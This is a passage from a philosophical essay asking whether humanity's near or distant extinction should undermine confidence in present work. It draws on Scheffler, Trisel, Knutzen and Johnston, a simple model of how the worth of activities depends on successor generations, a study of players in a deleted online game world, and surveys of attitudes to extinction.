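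The example of the girl in the well is less useful against someone who agrees that we should relieve pain but thinks that art, scholarship and political reform need permanence. Trisel's other arguments, which are meant to cover such work, are uneven. He compares leaving an everlasting trace to jumping to the moon. Nobody can jump that far or is upset about it, and he thinks both goals are unrealistic to adopt in the first place. But something we can't have may still be important. People with an incurable disease, for example, aren't comforted by knowing that nobody can cure it.

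Trisel's view also makes it hard to explain why Tolstoy's standard is unreasonable. Trisel believes that there are no objective standards of significance and that the ones we adopt reflect our desires and goals. If so, Tolstoy seems free to desire permanence and judge his life by it. Trisel does say that keeping permanence out of our standards will be to our advantage, but this is advice about how to feel better, and Tolstoy might accept it while still believing that his novels were pointless.

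A better argument starts from Trisel's view that works usually survive because they are important. People preserve a book because it has affected them or contributed something. But because people often value what lasts, they may come to think that lasting is what makes a work important. If *Anna Karenina* is a great novel, its greatness explains why it still has readers, and losing its last reader will not change how good it was. This argument doesn't depend on what would make Tolstoy happier, and it applies to exactly the sort of work that the selective opponent has in mind.

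Humanity's distant end would frustrate fewer ambitions than one might expect. Trisel quotes William Faulkner, who said that a writer wants to leave a scratch on the wall of oblivion that somebody will see a hundred or a thousand years later. Trisel considers this ambition grandiose, given how much people write, but a humanity that lasted a billion years would have time for a million such ambitions, one after another. Its end would frustrate only a writer who wanted readers forever.

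The distant end gives some people an excellent reason to lose confidence in what they are doing, because their justification depends on the results lasting forever. A revolutionary, for example, may justify terrible suffering now by saying it will lead to a perfect and permanent society. If all societies will end, that justification fails, and he should find another or stop. But most reformers don't need their results to be permanent. If they abolish child labour for ten thousand years, children will benefit even though those years will end.

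The philosopher Charles Hartshorne wrote that if humanity is not immortal, our achievements will one day be "exactly as if they had never been". Trisel replies that achievements are events, and nothing can undo an event. It will always be true that doctors eradicated smallpox, even when nobody is left to know it. This corrects Hartshorne, but it does not show that anything is worthwhile, because it will also always be true that somebody once counted the tiles in a bathroom. Eradicating smallpox was worthwhile because of the people it saved.

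### The purpose of the species

In *Was Alvy Right?*, a short essay on a philosophy blog, Tidman (2025) concludes that Alvy was right and his mother was wrong, but he claims much less than Tolstoy does. He describes four possible fates of the universe, depending on how dark energy, the unknown cause of its accelerating expansion, behaves in future. In three of them, the universe tears itself apart, becomes cold and dark, or collapses, and all intelligent life dies out. In the fourth, which Tidman calls less likely, it settles into a stable state and continues forever.

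Critics accuse Alvy of looking for purpose on the wrong scale, billions of years instead of a human lifetime. Tidman responds by distinguishing purpose *in* life from the purpose *of* life. Individuals create purpose in life through their decisions and actions, and can keep doing so in a universe that will end. The purpose of life belongs to the species as a whole, and Tidman thinks extinction threatens it much more seriously.

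Even if he is right, this does not excuse Alvy from his homework, which concerns his own life rather than the fate of the species. It is also unclear what extinction takes away from the species. Tidman suggests early in the essay that timescales have nothing to do with purpose, and later says that even the existence of a god would not guarantee our species one. If the universe turned out to be stable and humanity lasted forever, the physics would still not supply a purpose that humanity lacks now, so if the species has no purpose, the end of the universe is not the reason.

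Still, it makes sense to care about humanity as a whole as well as about individual lives. The end of humanity can be a loss even if humanity has no purpose.

### Sorrow without demoralisation

A milder view is that the distant end warrants sorrow but leaves our activities as worthwhile as they were. One reason to accept this view is that, on Scheffler's account, valuing a thing includes being open to feelings about how it fares. When we value things, he says, "we give hostages to fortune". Someone who values music and human company therefore has grounds for sorrow on realising that one day there will be no more of either. The account sets no time limit after which the loss stops counting, though Scheffler does not draw this conclusion himself.

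We can be sad that humanity will eventually end without accepting the premise that led Tolstoy to despair, that our achievements must last forever to be worthwhile. Trisel says we may be unable to stop wanting people to remember our achievements forever, but can refrain from using this wish as a standard for judging them. The disappointed wish is a reason to be sad, but everything we do has already failed only if we make permanence the standard. The members of a choir that will disband in the summer, for example, may be sad at every rehearsal from Easter onwards and still sing better than they ever have.

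Their sadness makes sense only because the singing is worth something. Likewise, if nothing people did were worth doing, there would be little to regret when they stopped. Fully accepting Alvy's conclusion would therefore remove most of the grounds for being sad about the end of the universe, and anyone who is sad about it has reason to doubt his conclusion.

Trisel would not go as far as sorrow. He concludes that once we stop including permanence in our standards, it will not matter whether humanity lasts for a long time. This assumes that humanity's end could matter only by making our efforts insignificant, but losses can matter in other ways. A friend's death matters a great deal even though it doesn't make her life's work insignificant.

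Trisel also suspects that the wish for a long human future is largely vanity. People in the far future might destroy our paintings, music and philosophy and deny that we ever existed, yet flourish with the help of our medicines, which they claim to have invented. He suspects that we would then no longer care how long they lasted, which would suggest that we mainly want appreciation from posterity. But this is another guess about how people would react, and a different reaction seems just as natural. A chemist who had spent her life developing one of those medicines might be furious about the theft and still be very glad that the drug worked.

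The milder view does not imply that everyone must feel sad. Trisel quotes the economist Lester Thurow's reply to a speaker who had compared the history of the earth to a flight around the world. Thurow said he didn't care whether humanity stayed on the plane for another eight feet or another three circuits. He could be right about the value of his own work. If he was missing something, it was the value of the people who would have lived, and a convinced pessimist would deny that their lives would have had any. Schopenhauer thought that pity might lead us to spare the next generation the burden of existing. Sorrow at the distant end is therefore warranted only if human life is good enough for its ending to be a loss.

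It is harder to say how deep the sorrow should be. In Boston Review, Johnston observes that we love our friends and relatives as mortals. We know roughly how long people live, and our care for them already makes some allowance for their deaths, unless they die young. We have no such familiar limit in mind for the species, and he thinks this may explain why its imminent end looks like a different kind of catastrophe. This also suggests that someone who had always thought of humanity as mortal could reasonably regard its end, after billions of years, much as people regard the death of a very old relative. She would be sorry, but she wouldn't think that anything had gone wrong, and she would have less need of Johnston's advice to put the subject out of her mind.

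## The case for keeping both attitudes

People can consistently be dismayed at a near end and calm about a distant one if delaying the end provides something that makes present activities worth doing. This answer, which rejects the parity claim, starts from Scheffler's impression that we stay calm as long as humanity will survive for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths. He doesn't think we would object to humanity lasting forever. Even the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that a person who never died would find life tedious, didn't say the same of a species that never died out.

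Scheffler reports this as a fact about people and is not sure that they have a reason for it, though he is "open to suggestions". A good suggestion has to apply to the infertility scenario, where nobody dies early, and has to bear on whether people's activities are worth doing, not only on how sad each end is.

### Ends that people could prevent

People can do something about the near ends they worry about. Scheffler mentions climate change and nuclear proliferation, and thinks we are fortunate to have more control over humanity's survival than over our own survival after death. It makes sense to worry about dangers we might avert and to stop worrying about the heat death of the universe, which nobody can do anything about.

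We may be able to prevent a near end but not the distant one, which is a good reason to work on nuclear disarmament and ignore entropy. But nobody in the infertility scenario can prevent the end, and it still dismays us. In P. D. James's novel, as Scheffler describes it, hopelessness even makes matters worse. The narrator recalls that suicides increased once people became convinced that the infertility was irreversible. The government still hopes that it may be temporary and opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. A catastrophe that people might prevent at least gives them something to do. If control were what mattered, the distant end should demoralise us more than a near end that we could still avert.

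### Disappointed expectations

Surprise explains the difference better, because people in the infertile world lose a future they were counting on. Timmerman uses this idea to explain why people might reasonably lament a near end even if it left their lives no worse overall. He thinks lament is appropriate when people lose something they had good reason to expect and that matters to who they now are. A woman may have turned down jobs and chosen where to live because she planned to have children. Schoolteachers and paediatricians would also lose futures around which they had built their lives. An end billions of years away takes no such future from anyone alive, so the two ends really do differ.

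However, this difference mainly justifies sorrow, as Timmerman's own example of the Griswold family suggests. The Griswolds study art history for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their first visit. They go on bicycle tours and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the museum. They are right to regret the lost paintings and the wasted preparation, but the bicycle tours were still worth taking. Similarly, a paediatrician in the infertile world has lost the career she expected, but this alone gives her no reason to doubt the value of what she does instead.

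Timmerman's example of the planet lost to a black hole applies the same idea impartially, to a world that turns out worse than we had reason to expect. He thinks most people reasonably expect life on earth to continue for hundreds of millions of years. Suppose we expected 800 million years, and astronomers then reduced the estimate to 400 million. If all those years would have been equally good, we would lose half as much expected good as we would from immediate extinction. Yet hardly anyone would be half as dismayed, and no engineer would abandon her plans for safer buildings. Timmerman claims only that expectations are one influence on which attitudes are appropriate, and the case of the reduced estimate suggests that something else makes a near end demoralising.

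The best test is a generation that never expected to have successors. Scheffler doubts that such people would be any more confident than the rest, because he finds it implausible that such grim knowledge would support their confidence.

People can live with knowledge that doesn't support their confidence. We grow up knowing that we will die, and we carry on working. The last generation might cope just as well, but some kinds of work would still be pointless for them. Growing up with the knowledge that she will be among the last people could spare a girl the shock felt by a woman who finds out at forty. But she has no more reason than the woman to train as a designer of cities for the next century, because nobody will be there to live in them.

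### A lifespan for the species

In Boston Review, Johnston observes that we love one another as mortals but have no familiar limit in mind for the species. This difference is more basic than our particular plans. He uses it against Scheffler, arguing that although we may find humanity's extinction more horrifying than the eventual death of everyone now alive, it doesn't follow that strangers matter more to us than our friends.

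This is a persuasive account of why a near end seems worse than ordinary mortality, but it is less helpful in explaining why a near end seems worse than a distant one. If we thought of humanity as having no limit, then any end should seem catastrophic, even one billions of years away. That would explain Alvy's reaction better than his mother's. To explain her calm, we have to suppose that people have a rough idea of a decent lifespan for humanity, and that another fifty years would fall short of it but another five billion would not.

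We judge individual deaths in this way, calling a death at nine premature but not a death at ninety-five, and we can say what the nine-year-old missed. It is much harder to say what a species would miss. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but without another civilisation for comparison we can't tell whether that is young or old. So we need some idea of what humanity still has to do, and one answer is that it has not finished what it started.

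### Unfinished business

In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett said it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it has been exciting so far and people have not yet completed some of its long projects. He regarded this as a personal preference that other people need not share. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, quotes Bennett's remark and looks for a reason in it that might apply to everyone.

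Knutzen distinguishes undertakings that are worth continuing from undertakings that are worth completing. Art is worth continuing, but it has no goal that would complete it. Picasso is supposed to have said, after visiting Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science does have a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and its value lies partly in getting closer to that goal. But the goal must be worth reaching for some independent reason, just as a climber needs a reason to finish a climb other than having started it.

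The value of reaching a goal also has a limit, because once people have reached it, more time adds nothing. A near end would interrupt science after a few centuries of rapid progress, but an end in five billion years might come long after scientists had learned all they could. This helps explain how humanity could die too young. Knutzen accepts that if humanity ran out of valuable goals, its extinction would not, on this view, be bad at all. This implication is less harsh than it sounds, because Knutzen offers the view as only part of a full explanation of why extinction is bad. It also helps to defend our calm about the distant end.

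Some very important goals give us no reason to want humanity to continue. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but Knutzen argues that it matters only if there will be people to feed. By contrast, finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to want humanity to continue.

All this explains why a near end would be regrettable. Whether it would also be demoralising depends on how humanity's goals relate to the work of individuals. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they don't live to see it. If a flood stops the race halfway, the early runners win nothing. So a physicist whose work is worthwhile mainly as a step towards a complete theory has a reason to lose heart at a near end but not at a distant one. A violinist has no such reason,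 because music has no final goal to reach. Knutzen also thinks it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's achievements chiefly because of our own small part in them. A physicist who agreed would still be sorry that science was left unfinished, but her sorrow would have little to do with her own contribution.

Humanity may never run out of things to do, however. Knutzen allows that parts of nature may be beyond our understanding, and that people may keep adding new projects. In that case the distant end, in the year five billion, will also interrupt people's work, but that work will not be ours. If later generations finish what we are working on, or take it as far as anyone can, they will have done what we needed them to do.

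The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?* supports this emphasis on our own projects. It compares an asteroid that kills everyone instantly and painlessly in 300 years with a future in which people interbreed with visiting aliens until no human beings remain. The second future seems far better, although humanity ends in both. Even the asteroid would be less of a catastrophe if alien archaeologists recovered our libraries and our culture became part of a galactic conversation. Scheffler is more attached to human beings in particular. He thinks a new species of persons might console us somewhat, but doubts that we would find it as good as our own survival. Both accounts still allow that successors of some kind could make up for part of the loss.

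The Oxford Uehiro Centre post then gives up most of this comfort, concluding that because the heat death of the universe will end every conversation, we must find meaning somewhere other than in a conversation that goes on indefinitely. It did not need to concede so much. A fire alarm at nine o'clock might ruin a conversation between friends, but the conversation is not ruined if they talk until two in the morning and go home when they have said what they wanted to say. One commenter on the post observed that a great deal of conversation can take place before the heat death.

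### A future that counts for less and less

Much of what people do doesn't fit neatly into finished or unfinished work. A good school helps its pupils and, through them, their own pupils and children, but there is no day on which it has achieved its purpose. A small model can illustrate how a near end could take away much of the worth of such activities while a distant end took away almost none. Its numbers are invented, and it doesn't come from Scheffler or his critics.

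Let w(k) be the worth of a generation's activities when k more generations follow it. Part of this worth, a, does not depend on successors. The rest comes from contributing to what the next generation does, and equals a fraction b of the worth of that generation's activities. The last generation has only the part that doesn't depend on successors:

w(0) = a

w(k) = a + b·w(k−1)

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.5. The last generation's activities are then worth 1. The activities of the generation before it are worth 1 plus half of its successors' 1, or 1.5, and those of the generation before that are worth 1 plus half of 1.5, or 1.75. Each extra generation adds half as much as the one before, so the total is about 1.999 when ten generations follow and never exceeds 2. Compared with that limit, having no successors halves the worth of what people do, while an end ten generations away, or about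 250 years, reduces it by only about one part in two thousand.

When b is less than 1, the upper limit is a/(1−b), and a generation with k successors falls short of this limit by a share of b^(k+1). For the last generation the missing share is simply b. With a = 1, different values of b give these results:

| b | w(0) | w(10) | Upper limit | Share missing for the last generation | Successors needed to come within 1% of the limit |
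|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.999 | 2 | 50% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.9 | 10 | 90% | 43 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.5 | 100 | 99% | 458 |

At four generations a century, 43 generations is a little over a thousand years, and 458 is about 11,500 years, roughly as long as people have been farming. So even if 99 per cent of the worth of our activities came from the future, humanity could provide almost all of it in far less than a billion years. People can therefore depend heavily on later generations and still have good reason to be calm about the distant end.

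Other values of a and b produce views that reject one of the two attitudes. If a = 0, no generation's activities have any worth, which is the strict regress. If b is small, a near end makes little difference, much as Wolf thinks. If b = 1, every extra generation adds the same amount, so worth grows without limit. Two billion years would be twice as good as one billion, and humanity could never have lasted long enough, although our activities would already have so much worth that despair would be an odd response. Keeping both attitudes requires a to be above zero and b to be well above zero but below 1.

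A loss of worth is not by itself a reason for demoralisation. The last generation's activities are still worth 1, and Wolf could say that this is plenty. But activities also take effort, and people give up other things to do them. Suppose that b = 0.5 and that the effort and sacrifice an activity requires add up to 1.6 in the same units. The activity is worth doing if two generations will follow, because it is then worth 1.75, but not if only one will, because it is then worth 1.5. An activity that requires 0.8 is worth doing even for the last generation. A gradual fall in worth can therefore make some projects no longer worth doing while others remain worthwhile.

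The main reason to think b is below 1 is that influence usually fades. A teacher affects her own pupils more than she affects their pupils. Scheffler also points out that values and cultures will change in ways we can't anticipate and might not welcome, so what we hand on may come to matter less. But some contributions don't fade, such as the invention of writing, which has helped every literate generation since. The model's smooth curve also fits some work badly, since cancer research might achieve little for four generations and then produce a cure in the fifth.

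It is also unclear how anyone could find out the true value of b. Johnston tries something similar in Boston Review, asking how much extra generations would matter to him. He imagines belonging to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity and includes everyone he cares about. If the tribe perishes now, the rest of humanity will recover its numbers in about four generations and then last for three more. He admits that he doesn't know whether he would give up the tribe to secure those extra generations. He also suspects that what people say they would choose differs from what they would actually do, partly because they want to think well of themselves. So the model shows that the two attitudes are consistent, but nobody has the measurements needed to show that both are right.

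### How long is enough?

People who agree about the near end and the distant end can still disagree about an end that falls in between. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post treats an asteroid 300 years from now as a threat to the meaning of what we do. Someone else might think 300 years is ample, since few people plan that far ahead. In the model, an end 300 years (twelve generations) away reduces the worth of our activities by a quarter if b = 0.9, but by only about one part in eight thousand if b = 0.5. Scheffler's phrase doesn't settle the matter, because "healthy" and "indefinitely long" don't specify a length of time.

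Some of our reasons for wanting humanity to continue may only require it to last a short time after we die. In Boston Review, Johnston suggests that each of us might have a self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue for just a few generations. He notes the unpleasant consequence that, from a purely self-regarding point of view, terrible global warming might then be acceptable if it came later. Scheffler thinks we want our friends to outlive us because their survival makes the future seem more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers, and he says we want people to remember us "at least for a while". A short period could satisfy these wishes too, since a guest who leaves at ten may be upset to hear that the party ended five minutes later, but not that it ended at three.

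Traditions need a longer future. Scheffler describes them as practices that people use to preserve what they value beyond any single lifetime, and the wish to preserve something has no time limit. A curator who loves the paintings in her museum doesn't want a fire to destroy them in 500 years, or in five million. But her task is to look after them and hand them on in good condition, and she can succeed completely even if some later curator fails. The eventual loss of the paintings gives her a reason for sorrow, but it would make her work pointless only if she had aimed for them to last forever.

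No single length of time is enough for everything people do. Homework may need one lifetime, an earthquake-proof bridge a century of traffic, and cancer research however long it takes to find a cure and treat a good many patients. The difference between a near end and a distant one can still be important, even if nobody can say where it begins. There is no birthday on which a death stops being premature, but a child's death is still very different from a very old woman's. If humanity ended in fifty years rather than a million, many projects would go unfinished and many people would miss out on help they could otherwise have received.

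The size of the change in attitude is harder to justify. If the worth of our activities rises a little with each extra generation, it seems strange that we should go from despair to calm. A defender of both attitudes should admit that intermediate dates call for intermediate attitudes. The change looks abrupt because the usual examples put the end either very soon after our deaths or billions of years away. Most long-term research would not be worth starting with twenty years left, but a good deal of it would be with two hundred, and we should then be correspondingly more confident. If people learned that humanity had exactly a thousand years left and lost all interest in their work, most of them would probably be making a mistake, and Wolf's advice to snap out of it would be good. They could defend their despair only if they depended on the future about as heavily as in the last row of the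 table, where an end in a thousand years takes away about two-thirds of the worth of what we do.

Johnston offers another way to measure what is enough. In his Boston Review essay, he suggests that if even a few people came close to the joy Spinoza found in understanding the world, the lights might have "burnt brightly enough" for humanity's existence to have been worthwhile. Anything after that would be "a well-earned bonus". This explains why it is so hard to name a number of years, since what matters is what people achieve in them. But it doesn't guarantee that a near end would come too soon, because Spinoza's own joy in the seventeenth century may already have been enough.

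Anyone who uses Johnston's measure to justify dismay at a near end must think that humanity has not yet done enough. Knutzen gives this view some support by pointing out that many of the most exciting discoveries are recent. Quantum mechanics is about a century old, and scientists decoded the human genome only about twenty years ago. A species that has just begun to learn so quickly may have a great deal left to discover, although its recent speed is weak evidence of how much remains.

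## The case that neither attitude rests on a reason

Hardly anyone's calm about humanity's distant end comes from working out how quickly the influence of their work will fade. Most people were calm before anyone offered them a justification, so even a good justification may have nothing to do with how they feel. The same could be true of the dismay they expect to feel at a near end. On this view, psychology can explain both attitudes, as it can explain why people feel dizzy on a high balcony with a secure railing, but neither is a response to a reason.

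An explanation of an attitude identifies its cause, whereas a justification gives a reason for holding it. Scheffler illustrates the difference with a dietary mineral deficiency that might make us lose confidence in everything we do. Nobody would cite the deficiency as evidence that their work was worthless. He thinks the end of humanity is different, because it would strike us as a reason why other things mattered less. So he accepts only half of the view that neither attitude rests on a reason. He doubts that we have a reason for our calm, but he thinks our dismay would at least seem to us to have one.

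### Billions of years

Scheffler suggests that we are calm about the distant end because we don't know how to use ideas such as "billions of years" or "the end of the universe" when judging what matters, and may not even fully grasp them. We make these judgements from a much narrower perspective. A person deciding whether to retrain as a nurse, for instance, thinks about the next few years and perhaps the rest of her career. We cannot easily combine that perspective with one vast enough to include the end of the universe, and when we try, he says, we are "simply confounded". We also get little practice, since few situations require it.

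If he is right, our calm about the distant end is closer to having no attitude to it at all. We are like a climber who is calm without having looked at the map, rather than one who has studied the route and judged it safe.

But the difficulty of grasping such a length of time doesn't explain why people are calm about it. Someone who couldn't grasp billions of years might just as easily panic, as if the universe were ending next week. This may be Alvy's trouble, and the doctor replies by trying to correct his sense of scale. Scheffler's explanation also has to assume that when people can't fit a fact into their ordinary thinking, they carry on without it. This is plausible, since people have to attend to dinner and tomorrow's deadlines but not to the heat death.

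People's reaction to an end in ten thousand years would be a better test. That is a long time, but people can comprehend it, and engineers plan stores for nuclear waste that must stay sealed for about as long. If people were as calm about that date as about one billions of years away, the size of the number could not fully explain their calm. If they became uneasy as soon as they could picture the date, Scheffler's suggestion would gain a good deal of support.

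Even if the suggestion is correct, our calm might still be justified. A woman may be relaxed about flying only because she has never thought about crashes. But flying is very safe, so her ease is appropriate even though she has no reason for it. In the same way, the gradual fading of our influence could make calm about the distant end appropriate, whatever causes that calm. To show that nothing supports the calm, someone would also have to refute the justifications philosophers have proposed, and Scheffler doesn't attempt this in his remarks about scale.

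### Natural selection

Harry Frankfurt offers a similar explanation of our wish for humanity to continue. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he questions whether the wish is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, and suggests that the explanation may be little more than that "natural selection has ensured that we have those desires". The reviewer criticizes this as well-worn Darwinian reductionism.

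Frankfurt's and Scheffler's suggestions could together explain both attitudes. People who cared about children left more descendants, so we may have inherited a horror of a world without any. Nobody's chances of having descendants depended on how they felt about the death of the Sun, so we inherited no particular feelings about that. But this account is a guess. Natural selection favours concern for one's own offspring more directly than concern for the species, and people without children also want humanity to continue.

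Scheffler had already considered an explanation of this kind in his lectures, for the related desire that people we care about should outlive us. He argues that an evolutionary explanation of this desire would not show that we lack it or that it isn't genuine. Nobody thinks that because eyesight and parental love evolved, we don't really see or parents don't really love their children.

This is correct, but a desire can be genuine even if there is no reason to have it. The example of eyesight may even help Frankfurt. We have grounds to trust our eyes because seeing accurately helped our ancestors survive. A horror of extinction might have helped them have more children whether or not extinction was bad, so the origin of that horror gives us no similar grounds to trust it.

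The example of parental love is more useful to Scheffler. A father who learns why evolution made him love his daughter has as much reason to feed her as before, because his reason was that she was hungry. Similarly, an engineer in the infertility scenario abandons her plans for safer buildings because nobody will live in them, and a theory about her ancestors does not strengthen or weaken that reason. Frankfurt's suggestion may therefore explain the general horror people expect to feel at a near end, but it does not discredit the reasons they could give for dropping particular projects.

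### Forgetting about the end

If the thought of humanity's end lowers our spirits without giving us a reason to be low, it may be sensible to avoid it. Johnston gives this advice in Boston Review, where he says that ignorance of how humanity will end is helpful, if not exactly bliss. He exempts people who assess extinction risks for a living or work in fields that could wipe us out, such as biological warfare. He thinks everyone else should follow Spinoza, who wrote that a free person's wisdom is "a meditation not on death, but on life". Spinoza was advising individuals about their own deaths, and Johnston thinks the advice suits the death of the species even better.

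However, Johnston thinks there is a reason for our calm. He says it would be "a terrible mistake" to let humanity's eventual end demoralise us, because human lives already contain so much that is good in itself. He sees forgetting as a way to hold on to an attitude that is correct anyway.

The view that no reason supports either attitude is less comforting than Wolf's, even for people who are calm. They may be like a patient who nods when the doctor tells him he has a few months to live, then goes home and plans a holiday for the following year. He is calm only because the news has not sunk in. When it does, he may be distraught, but nobody will think he has become less rational. A good objection is that the patient's illness will ruin his holiday, whereas the heat death of the universe will not ruin ours. But this difference is a reason to be calm about the distant end, and the view says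 we have no such reason.

### A game world about to disappear

Hiller argues that how people value future generations is an empirical issue, and that philosophers interested in it should engage with social science. The suggestions about scale and natural selection are empirical. But Scheffler points out that, outside fiction and philosophy, we never experience the reactions we would have to an imminent end. Researchers cannot put people in the infertility scenario, so they have to study substitutes.

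In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) analysed about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did in a trial of the online fantasy game *ArcheAge*. The Korean company XLGames ran the trial for eleven weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and then deleted every character and everything the players had earned or built. The paper's title contradicts a saying the researchers attribute to Martin Luther, that he would still plant his apple tree if he knew the world would go to pieces tomorrow.

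As the end approached, most players went on behaving much as before. They did not spend their game money faster, although it would soon be worthless. Chat in the channels for group activities did not become gloomier, and in one of them it grew steadily happier. The game classes killing a character of one's own race as murder. Murders became more common relative to permitted combat in roughly the last third of the trial, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks.

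The researchers also compared players' last days with their earlier days, looking for activities that had become unusually frequent or rare. Among the 22,945 players who had logged in on at least five days, 41 per cent showed such a change. Players who stayed until the end exchanged more messages and items and formed more groups, but did much less to improve their characters by gaining levels and completing quests. Kang and colleagues conclude that people do not work towards the future when the world is about to end.

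Players who quit earlier, while the game world carried on, also stopped improving their characters on their last day, which makes this conclusion doubtful. For both these players and those who stayed to the end, gaining levels and changing abilities were the most neglected activities, and quests were not far behind. Players who are about to leave therefore seem to lose interest in their characters' progress whether or not everyone else is leaving too. Early quitters resemble people who die while humanity continues, and players who stayed resemble people who die when humanity does. If the end of the world had a further demoralising effect, the two groups should behave differently.

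There is some evidence that players who stayed differed from those who quit early. When the researchers examined which changes tended to occur together, they found 28 kinds of reduced activity among those who stayed and only four among early quitters. But early quitters were more inclined to attack other players on their last day. They had also chosen to leave, probably out of boredom, so they are a poor model of people who die while still absorbed in their lives.

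Gaining levels benefits only the player's character, so it becomes pointless once the player leaves. Cancer research can still help other people after the researcher dies. Scheffler describes games as "self-contained bubbles of significance", in which putting a hotel on a Monopoly square can matter a lot despite having no importance outside the game. The *ArcheAge* players' real lives continued, and XLGames ran further trials before launching the game. The study is good evidence of how people treat investments that will soon vanish, but weak evidence of how they would react to the end of humanity.

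### How bad people think extinction would be

In a survey of 183 Americans by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 2019), 78 per cent said that human extinction would be bad. The researchers' main experiments adapted a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to 100. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the step from 80 to 100, which adds fewer deaths but removes humanity's future.

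The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to different versions of the question. The table shows what percentage of the participants asked about the two steps found extinction uniquely bad.

| What the catastrophe does | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Makes people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
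| Kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but survivors' descendants would have a long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

The version in which people cannot have children is the closest to the infertility scenario. With no deaths involved, British participants were twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which fits Scheffler's suggestion that horror at premature deaths can hide a concern for humanity's future. The American increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Even in the British sample, slightly more than half thought that going from no sterility to 80 per cent was worse than going from 80 per cent to total sterility, which would end humanity. That counts against the idea that everyone is overwhelmingly horrified by extinction, although mass childlessness would be terrible even if humanity survived.

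The reminder roughly doubled the percentage in both countries. It told people that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to have a long future, but could not recover from a complete one. This should have been obvious, so its effect suggests that many participants had overlooked the future rather than considered it and found it unimportant. People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. These results support the suspicion that we are calm about humanity's end partly because we don't think about it.

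They are much weaker evidence about demoralisation. Schubert and colleagues asked how bad extinction would be, not whether people would still see any point in their work, and none of their versions varied when extinction would happen. They also put the original question to 28 people who considered reducing such risks the most important cause, and 24 found extinction uniquely bad. People can evidently hold this view and still be highly motivated, at least while they think they can help to prevent extinction.

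### Living with a 5 per cent chance

Many people also say that humanity may end fairly soon. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese participants how likely this was within about a century. The median answer was 5 per cent among the Americans and 15 per cent among the Chinese participants. Across their three surveys, 66 to 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad.

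Yet they didn't treat it as an emergency. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But when another sample was asked about it on its own, 63 per cent agreed that it should be society's very highest priority.

This is a problem for Scheffler's explanation, because people can imagine a century. If they believe there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction within a lifetime and still get on with their work, the vastness of billions of years cannot be all that keeps them calm. But a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a near end is a good reason to keep working. The percentages may not reflect settled beliefs either. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3.1 per cent of participants expected extinction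 within a hundred years.

Two experiments tested whether people's priorities respond to arguments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, some participants first thought about a risk to a city of a million people. As a result, the median extinction risk at which they would make prevention the top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave preventing extinction no more weight against other issues than before. In the other, with 568 Americans, some participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences, which didn't change their priorities either.

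An attitude that stays the same whatever people learn probably doesn't depend on reasons, so these results give some support to the view that our attitudes to humanity's end don't. The support is limited because the participants may have had reasons that the experiments didn't address. They may have cared more about relieving present suffering, or doubted that anyone knew how to make extinction less likely. The British and American participants who received Schubert's reminder did change their judgements of how bad extinction would be, so people's views about humanity's end respond to some considerations, even if their priorities are harder to change.

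### Recovering from bad news

Research on bereavement bears on Wolf's prediction that people would recover from the news of a near end. Scheffler discusses this research in a note on the philosopher Dan Moller's article "Love and Death" (2007), which draws on findings that people who lose a spouse or partner are surprisingly resilient. Our surprise suggests that we expect such losses to affect us more than they do. If we make the same mistake about the end of humanity, the afterlife conjecture may exaggerate how long people would remain demoralised.

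Bereavement is an imperfect guide, however. Scheffler points out that Moller is concerned with losses that have already happened, while his own conjecture is about losses people foresee. The infertile world would also lack some of what helps bereaved people recover. A widow can take comfort in a new grandchild or train for a new career, but the last generation would have no grandchildren and fewer careers worth training for. The findings are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of lasting despair, including Scheffler's, but they don't show that people would recover.

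According to Scheffler, Moller sees this resilience as a kind of emotional shallowness, a failure to register how valuable our loved ones were. If that can be true of a widower who is cheerful after six months, it could also be true of the last generation, and of people today who are calm about the heat death of the universe. Better evidence about adaptation could therefore show that people would regain their confidence, but it would not settle whether Wolf is right, because it could not show whether they were seeing their work accurately or had stopped taking in what was about to happen.

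### Is it irrational to be calm without a reason?

People have many attitudes for which they can give no reason. A woman who prefers the sea to the mountains but cannot say why isn't irrational. If Scheffler's defence of the comfort we take in being outlived by friends also covers our calm about humanity's distant end, that calm can lack a reason without being irrational, as long as it rests on no false belief or error of reasoning.

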